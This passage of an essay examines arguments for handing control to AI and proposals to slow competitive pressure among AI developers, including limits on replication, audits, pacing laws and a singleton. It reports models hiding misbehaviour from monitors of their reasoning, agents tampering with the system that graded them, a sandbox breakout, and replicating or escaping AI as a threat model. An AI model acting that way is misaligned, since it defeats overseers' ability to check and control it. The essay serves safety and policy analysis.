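This is the hardest of the three arguments to answer, because its main point is correct. A value's origin doesn't show whether the value is good. But that also means an AI's success in competition doesn't count in favour of its values. People would go on caring about their friends even if a biologist proved that caring lowered their fitness, so fitness isn't their reason for caring. Hundreds of millions of people use contraception, which shows how little they care about fitness for its own sake.

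The ape's case persuades us because we benefited. Carlsmith's locust, an agent that wants only to expand, could just as well say it was lucky that nobody had protected human values. Somebody has to judge the particular values, and can do so only by the standards we already have, which further thought may improve.

Carlsmith gives a more general reason for looking. He uses "deep atheism" to mean a distrust of both nature and intelligence, since neither has any built-in tendency towards good. Getting better at chess, for example, does not make a chess program more likely to help the meek. He says competition deserves the same distrust because it rewards power, which "is unfortunately not the same as goodness".

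Philosophers who believe in objective moral truths may reply that a mind that can reflect on its aims, unlike a chess program, would discover those truths as it discovers mathematics. Perhaps it would, but it might still not care about them, just as plenty of intelligent people have done things they knew were wrong.

### "Competition left us no choice"

An excuse is more modest than any of these arguments. The speaker agrees that the outcome is bad and denies only being to blame for it. Many philosophers accept that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. So if competition really leaves a company no choice, the company does nothing wrong by going along with it.

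Most of the difficulty is in deciding what "can" means. A person locked in a room can't attend a meeting, but a company that would lose customers by testing its models for another month can still test them. How large a loss excuses somebody is a moral question, and the answer depends on who else gets hurt. AI companies are under much less pressure than the two English sailors who, starving in a lifeboat in 1884, killed and ate their cabin boy. The jury found that the sailors would probably have died otherwise, but the court still convicted them of murder, though the Crown reduced the death sentence to six months in prison.

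The excuse also covers only a company's failure to act alone. If no developer can hold back by itself without falling behind, each can still publish what it knows about the dangers and support rules that would bind everyone. A company that says it has no choice while lobbying against such rules loses most of its excuse, because it is helping to keep itself in that position.

In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Ben Rhodes (2026), a former adviser to President Obama, describes how several such excuses can form a circle. He writes that the leaders of AI companies say only the government can slow them down, while the government says the market will set the pace. Both add that they couldn't stop anyway because of China. Each may be telling the truth about the pressure it feels, but each also adds to the pressure on the others.

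Power can also pass to AI without anyone announcing a decision. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, points out that people already do many of the things for AI systems that Bostrom feared the systems would do for themselves. Companies guard their models against theft and interference, improve them, and buy them chips and electricity. They do this for their own reasons, but the AI ends up with more and more of the control. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and tools. By September it had written over 90% of the company's codebase, according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

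Estep's account is more useful for assigning responsibility than a story about runaway machines, because people take every step in it. They may not intend the overall result, but that is a weaker defence once someone has published a plausible description of where the steps lead.

The excuse does work for some people. A junior engineer whose resignation would change nothing isn't to blame for the arms race. But an outcome can be terrible even if it is nobody's fault, and people can still try to prevent the harm, as they do when they build sea walls against hurricanes.

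### Words that do the arguing

Huxley complained in 1893 that "fittest" sounds like "best", though it only describes what does well in particular conditions. If the northern hemisphere froze again, he said, the fittest living things might be lichens and microscopic algae.

"Outcompete" similarly suggests that the winner won fairly and deserved to, but a subscription can outcompete its rivals by being hard to cancel. "Successor" and "mind children" suggest a family inheritance. Parents choose what to leave their children, though, so AI systems that displaced people against their will would not be their heirs.

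Some descriptions also give humanity a purpose. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who writes that "man evolved to mine the silicon". Musk, who once opposed Page's view, now describes the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a success for "a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do. Programmers write bootloaders for that purpose, but nobody designed humans for anything, so the comparison assumes the purpose it's supposed to show.

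"Selfish" biases readers in the opposite direction. Hendrycks uses it without implying intention, but most readers take it to mean bad character, so they may condemn a system before learning whether it hurt anyone. A simple precaution with all these words is to replace them with "gets copied more" and see how much of the argument still holds.

### From danger to control

People who fear competition can also move from "is" to "ought", and Carlsmith's lecture traces how. Someone who trusts neither nature nor rival agents will conclude that good outcomes need somebody to steer towards them. They will want that somebody to have the right values, and no other agent's values are as close to theirs as their own. Their distrust of competition, which was reasonable, has then led them to plan to run the universe themselves.

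"Selection is dangerous" doesn't justify imposing control without further premises: that the controller would do better than the competition, that control would work, and that it would be right to impose it on people who disagree. People most often leave out the last premise. A rule that permitted anything that reduces danger would have permitted most of history's tyrannies, because their leaders could usually point to some danger. Patel's list of topics for his 2024 interview with Carlsmith included how to avoid ending up like Stalin in the urge to control the future.

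Huxley saw this trap in his own comparison of society to a garden, which might lead someone to want to weed out some of its people. He called a state that did so a pigeon-fancier's polity and rejected it, partly because he thought nobody was wise enough to choose who should remain and partly because it would destroy the sympathy that holds a society together.

Sutton accuses AI safety campaigners of wanting something similar. In a 2025 speech reported in BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he compared calls to pause AI, limit its computing power or align it with people's goals to the "centralized control" of people through tariffs, sanctions and limits on speech. He called the two sets of arguments "eerily similar" and said that fear drives both. He prefers decentralised cooperation, in which people or machines pursue different goals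 to their mutual benefit, though he admits that humans often "suck" at it.

Sutton is right that control needs a justification of its own. But training a model to do what its users ask is like censoring a citizen only if the model already has a citizen's claims, which Sutton would have to show. Fear isn't a sign of error either, since people also fear real dangers such as fire.

In his essay *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith looks for an alternative to surrender and domination. He points out that people already have ways of living beside others whose values they dislike, such as tolerance, property and keeping promises, and he thinks some of this could extend to AIs. That would be much better than either side ruling the other, but it requires both sides to keep to it, so it is least reliable where one becomes far stronger.

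### The argument over handing over

In November 2026 the AI industry began to argue in public about whether people will, and should, hand decisions to superintelligent AI. An Axios article of 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), cited people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic. They said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems instead of fighting to keep it.

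Mills linked this view to earlier remarks by Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei told the *New York Times* that when lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. That month he also argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. The article included his statement that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

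Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that Amodei responded the same day. He said he did not believe humans should "surrender human free will" to AI and called the suggestion that he did "absurd". He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that Axios had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI finishing a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its report.

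Observers disagreed about the denial. The Straits Times noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his previous remarks, though Castro reports that he pointed to essays and interviews in which he had supported democratic oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with everything he knew Amodei had said in public. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz's account of Amodei and Williams's account of the other leaders can both be accurate, since a chief executive can reject a view that some of his staff hold.

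Rival executives sided with human control. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called the idea terrible. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning because they repeat slogans about human agency without building anything different. All these companies compete for customers and public approval, so none of their statements is disinterested. Castro suggests that the companies may disagree less in practice than they seem to.

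The case for a handover that Mills describes rests on AI's performance, not its fitness. Its supporters say that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide is irrational or even unethical, just as it would be to insist on human drivers after self-driving cars have proved safer. That's a strong argument for tasks with an agreed aim. But a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination, and politics is largely an argument about which aims to pursue. An AI could be better than any minister at predicting a tax's effects without being entitled to decide who should pay it.

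Scott Alexander goes further in a passage Teslo quotes. He says that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. His argument depends on the AI being good, so it isn't a selection argument either. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was good, and when most of humanity would get to consent. An AI that was fully aligned with people might also return the decision to them.

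Others in the industry argue from competition. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon admits, in a post Mowshowitz quotes, that it's easy to oppose a handover in principle. But he says betting on AI has been the best predictor of success for any organisation in recent decades, and that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to it whatever their original goals were. He may be right about the trend, but the growth of those organisations gives the rest of us no reason to be pleased.

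Teslo also met an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but he thought nobody could stop superintelligence now, and the alternative he feared most was that everyone would die. He had taken the inevitability step but not the acceptance step, since he still thought the outcome was second best. In practice, believing an outcome is inevitable can have much the same effect as accepting it, because people don't work hard to prevent something they think is unavoidable.

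Dean Ball, who leads long-range thinking at OpenAI, thinks this mood is common. In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry share a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. He said they agree on this because they find it inevitable, not because they think it good. Ball despises this consensus and argues that its followers expected AI to have caused far more unemployment by now than it has. A version of the lecture appeared on OpenAI's website in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views are his own.

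But Ball also said that if companies run by AI start to beat those run by people, many basic principles of liberalism "may well have to go out the window". Some might, such as the assumption that most adults can earn a living by working. But people's claim to govern themselves has never depended on their being the most efficient managers. If it had, a well-run foreign company would always have been entitled to take over a badly run country.

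## What could weaken or redirect the pressure

People who want to keep governing themselves have to change some part of the competition, because disapproving of it won't slow it down. In the worked example with corner-cutting agents, auditors changed which agents survived, and retraining changed what their copies were like. Other proposals would restrict copying or get competitors to slow down together. All of these measures could help, but each also gives someone a reason not to comply while others do.

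### Who may make copies

Müller and colleagues would start by "gating" replication, so that no AI system could make or start a copy of itself without human permission. They would also treat variants of a model as genetic material. These variants include fine-tuned versions (models given extra training), mergers of two models, and adapters (small add-on files that change how a model behaves).

Identity checks at cloud companies could shrink a population of escaped programs even if some copies got through. Suppose each program makes three working copies of itself, on average, before somebody deletes it. If the checks block 60% of the copies, each program still leaves an average of 1.2 successors, and the population grows sixfold in ten rounds of copying. If they block 70%, the average is 0.9, and the population falls by about two-thirds over the same ten rounds. Epidemiologists use the same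 arithmetic to work out how many people to vaccinate. The calculation assumes that all copies are equally easy to block, which would gradually stop being true as the easy ones disappeared.

But cloud companies compete for customers, and checks are a nuisance. If one large host drops them to win business, the blocked share can fall back below the two-thirds needed here. Developers also have good reasons to copy agents quickly. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Nobody could approve those one at a time, so permission would have to cover whole batches, and somebody would have to tell an ordinary batch from a dangerous one.

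Rana and Singh suggest looking for five properties in the whole system around a model:

- It can start new copies or instances without help.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later copies.
- Something varies them, as when an agent rewrites its own instructions.
- Something rewards some variants over others, such as a benchmark, revenue or success at evading deletion.
- It can reach the outside world, for example through a browser, a cloud account or a robot.

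The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market inherited prompts, varied, and were selected by money. But a separate program copied them, and they could reach nothing outside the experiment, so they were harmless. An ordinary coding agent may have all five of these properties to some degree. It can start helper agents, save notes for later sessions, edit its own instructions and use the internet, and its developer keeps whatever customers like. Rana and Singh don't say how much of any property is too much.

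Their release rules are firmer. An agent must not acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself unsupervised. Developers must record each variant's ancestry, run it in a sandbox (a sealed environment), and give it a digital signature they can revoke. They must also test in advance whether it accepts being shut down in unfamiliar conditions.

Compliance with these rules is easy to check on paper but harder to achieve in practice. Revoking a signature stops a model only on machines that check signatures, and anyone who has downloaded the model can run it on a machine that doesn't. A sandbox can leak, as OpenAI's did before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

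### What the systems are like

Hendrycks also wants to change AI systems' values. Since people don't agree on the right moral theory, he suggests giving an AI a "moral parliament". If people think utilitarianism, the view that only total well-being matters, is 40% likely to be right, its delegates get 40% of the seats, and delegates of other theories share the rest. The AI simulates their bargaining and acts on the result. In his example, the utilitarians want to replace humans with happier machines, while the Kantians, who care more about rules than results, refuse to let anyone kill people. They could settle on keeping humans alive and looking after them very well.

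A good objective doesn't help if a system only appears to have it. Hendrycks therefore also proposes checks inside the system. If an AI could assert only what it believed, people could ask it about its plans. But he expects selection to favour systems that sincerely believe their dangerous plans are safe, because they would pass this check. Humans often deceive themselves too. In a survey he cites, 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field.

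He has more hope for an artificial conscience, a separate module that examines each action an AI is considering and removes the immoral ones. It would keep working even when nobody was watching the AI. He also proposes that people or other AIs inspect a model's inner workings for signs of deception, though he accepts that those workings may be too complicated to read.

An AI agent's conscience has to be accurate to survive in a market. Suppose it wrongly blocks 2% of harmless actions and a typical job takes fifty steps. Only 36% of jobs would finish without an interruption, and customers would soon look for an agent without a conscience, or for the setting that turns it off. If it wrongly blocked only 0.1%, 95% of jobs would finish uninterrupted, and few customers would bother. Research that makes safeguards less annoying may therefore do more to keep them in use than making them stricter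 would.

Gray Swan found very different rates of cheating in models sold in the same market, which is decent evidence that developers can change traits if they try. It's less clear that the changes last. In the worked example, where corner-cutters spread 1.1 times as fast as cautious agents, retraining had to correct about 9% of the corner-cutters' copies each round to eliminate them. If they spread 1.5 times as fast, it would have to correct a third. A developer has to pay for this retraining in every generation, and has less reason to do so when models that cheat sell well.

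### What pays

A trait that puts an AI system at a competitive disadvantage is more likely to survive if something rewards it. Lo and Zhao point out that the reward has to go specifically to the systems with the trait. If careful AI makes the whole population healthier, the customers of careless AI benefit too, so the careful systems gain no advantage over their rivals.

Liability makes carelessness more expensive, but a developer can't lose more than it owns. Suppose skipping a test saves a developer $2 million and adds a 0.1% chance of an accident that does $5 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $5 million, so a developer that had to pay for all of it would run the test. But a developer with assets of $1 billion has an expected loss of only $1 million, so it would save money by skipping the test. Compulsory insurance for the full $5 billion would correct this if insurers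 could tell who had run the test, but someone would again have to check.

Scrutiny also gives companies a reason to look good. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that changed how its engines ran during emissions tests. AI models have already done something similar. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that showed up in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour and continued it. In the OpenAI evaluation that led to the July break-in, roughly 1,200 agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

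Auditors are under selection too. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, lenient ones get more clients. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied this among factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. When the researchers instead assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements, the auditors became much more truthful and the factories cut their pollution.

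The lesson about who hires the auditor probably carries over to AI, though an AI's honesty is harder to measure than smoke. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, argues that with only about five leading developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. It was commenting on a proposal for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release under the proposal, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so a shortage of staff would be enough to let a model out before its evaluation was finished.

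Large buyers can also raise or lower standards. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take over the arrangement. Anthropic lost business by holding to a limit, and its rivals stood to gain. Nearly a thousand employees at OpenAI and Google urged their companies not to give in.

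Employees have some power because good AI researchers are scarce. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top".

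The incentive is real, but the evidence for its strength is the testimony of the man who benefits from it. It works only for practices that job applicants can see. And if the most careful researchers all join one company, the others have fewer people who would object.

### Slowing down together

Developers could also agree to compete less hard. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They said that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for pacing it.

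The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, but none of them promised to use it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. That could matter in a stag hunt, where developers hold back only if they expect others to. But the statement changes only what people have declared, so a company that races still earns what it did before.

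Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve its models more slowly. His November essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and government power to block risky training. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. According to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026), Anthropic already observes a 14-day version of this wait.

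Suppose each generation of AI takes half as long to develop as the one before, starting at 180 days. The tenth would take about eight hours. A 60-day wait per generation would limit each developer to about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait to about four. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26. Selection acts once per generation, so a wait would slow both good and bad changes. It wouldn't alter which traits spread, but the power to block training would, because a developer whose model looked dangerous would lose its investment in that model.

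Amodei calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", although Axios reported that Anthropic had become the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June. The two positions are compatible if the mechanism is for emergencies, but they leave unclear what would count as an emergency.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company writes the rules to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Some people who want regulation share the worry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave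 the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

One way to judge the charge is to compare which companies each measure would burden most. If audits and inside evaluators cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion. This part of the plan could well protect the leaders, unless the law exempts smaller companies. The speed limit, however, would hold back whoever has the strongest model while everyone else catches up, so it would be odd for the leader to ask for it if its only aim were to stay ahead.

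Sacks had made a different objection in September, that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). That is true of a company acting alone, but an agreement among competitors to hold back their products can break antitrust law, so they may need the government's permission to slow down together.

On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman made OpenAI's own proposal, that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A developer could pass a limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. If rivals enforced this, developers would have a competitive reason to spend money on safeguards, because they would need them to go further.

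The limits require a way to measure capability, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that predicting the next word is about as hard as guessing among eight equally likely words. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

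Kaplan also thinks the measure would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results and can make it far better at a task without making it better at predicting text. He seems to be right. Developers would compete just as hard on the abilities the measure missed, using a kind of training that can reward cheating. Pachocki and Kaplan had both signed the July letter, so they both want some way to slow down, though they disagree about how to measure speed.

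None of this would bind China. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports, and he welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline gives neither government a reason to slow down, though it might help them correct some false alarms. The export restrictions are harder to assess because, in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a longer lead lets the leader be more careful, but greater enmity makes it less careful, and the restrictions probably increase both the lead and the enmity.

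### The rules in December 2026

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) set out the main state laws. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September, is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports the accord's deadlines for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

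| | Starts | Main duties | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days | Mostly what companies declare |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Mostly what companies declare, with small fines |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Possibly what pays, if the auditors are strict |
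| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | What companies declare, unless somebody acts on the audits |

New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a first violation costs at most $1 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered and a much smaller share for the largest, so the fine alone is unlikely to make developers more careful.

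Declarations can still change rewards indirectly. A company that publishes a promise and breaks it may face lawsuits from customers or investors. Incident reports could also show buyers and insurers which developers have the most accidents, something they currently have to guess. However, a company that looks hard for problems will find more of them, so judging companies by a simple count of incidents would put vigilant ones at a disadvantage. Protecting whistleblowers helps because employees can then report problems that the company chose not to look for.

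The accord requires the six companies to hire their auditors by the end of December, but the minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled what counts as adequate, which is close to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

Amodei defends modest first laws by arguing that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what the dangers would look like or how to test for them, so detailed rules would probably have missed the real risks. He no longer thinks disclosure is enough. In a framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers also answer to a government agency with the authority to act on test results.

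Congress could create such an agency, but not easily. Democrats take control of both houses in January, according to Parekh, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill has to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Altman and Musk had responded favourably to Amodei's general call for a slower pace in September, but the specific legislative proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

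### One authority for everyone

Every remedy so far fails to cover someone, whether a careless host, a foreign developer or a state that hasn't signed. Bostrom concluded in his 2004 essay on human evolution that remedies with such gaps fail in the long run. A country could tax agents that care only about growth and spend the money on music and leisure, but it would then grow more slowly than a neighbour that didn't. Only a tax that applied everywhere would change which agents spread without putting whoever imposed it at a disadvantage.

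Bostrom calls the authority that could impose such a tax a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. It could end arms races, stop settlers from using up the resources of space, and deliberately change which traits succeed. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form.

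A singleton could be a democratic republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise leaves people alone. It could also be a moral code that spreads because its followers favour one another. Hendrycks describes a similar form of collective enforcement, which he calls an AI "Leviathan". AIs with different aims would band together, with human help, to restrain any AI that tried to seize power. He admits that this fails if one AI is stronger than all the others combined, and that the group might turn against people.

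The main danger of a singleton is that its failure would affect everyone. When one country becomes a tyranny or ruins its economy, people can leave, neighbours can intervene, and everyone can see that life is better elsewhere. None of this would be possible under a bad singleton, because it would have no neighbours. With good enough surveillance, it might also last for ever. Even a well-meaning singleton could do equally lasting damage if it were mistaken about what makes life worth living.

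Suppose any government has a 0.1% chance each year of turning tyrannical. If there are many countries and a tyranny lasts 50 years on average, about 5% of them will be tyrannies at any time. A singleton with the same yearly risk, but whose tyranny would be permanent, has a 63% chance of having become a tyranny within 1,000 years. The difference comes entirely from whether anyone can end a tyranny once it begins. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies inside it to reduce the danger, though a bad one could abolish them.

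If one country or company tried to impose a singleton by force while others were still strong, it could start the war that the singleton was supposed to prevent. A singleton that everyone agreed to would be safer, but governments able to agree on one could probably agree on export rules and inspections first.

Partial remedies may be a better choice than a singleton for now, even though each will probably fail eventually. Selection takes time, even with AI, and a few decades of imperfect audits and limits on copying could be enough to find out whether the worst traits spread and whether defenders can contain them. People can also repeal an audit law that turns out badly. They can still form a singleton later if they have to, but once they form one, they may never be able to undo it.

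That argument weakens if one developer gets far ahead in the meantime. Bostrom considered a singleton a plausible result of a breakthrough in AI, since whoever made the breakthrough could use the lead to stop everyone else from catching up. A speed limit that holds back the strongest model makes this less likely if all developers near the front obey it.
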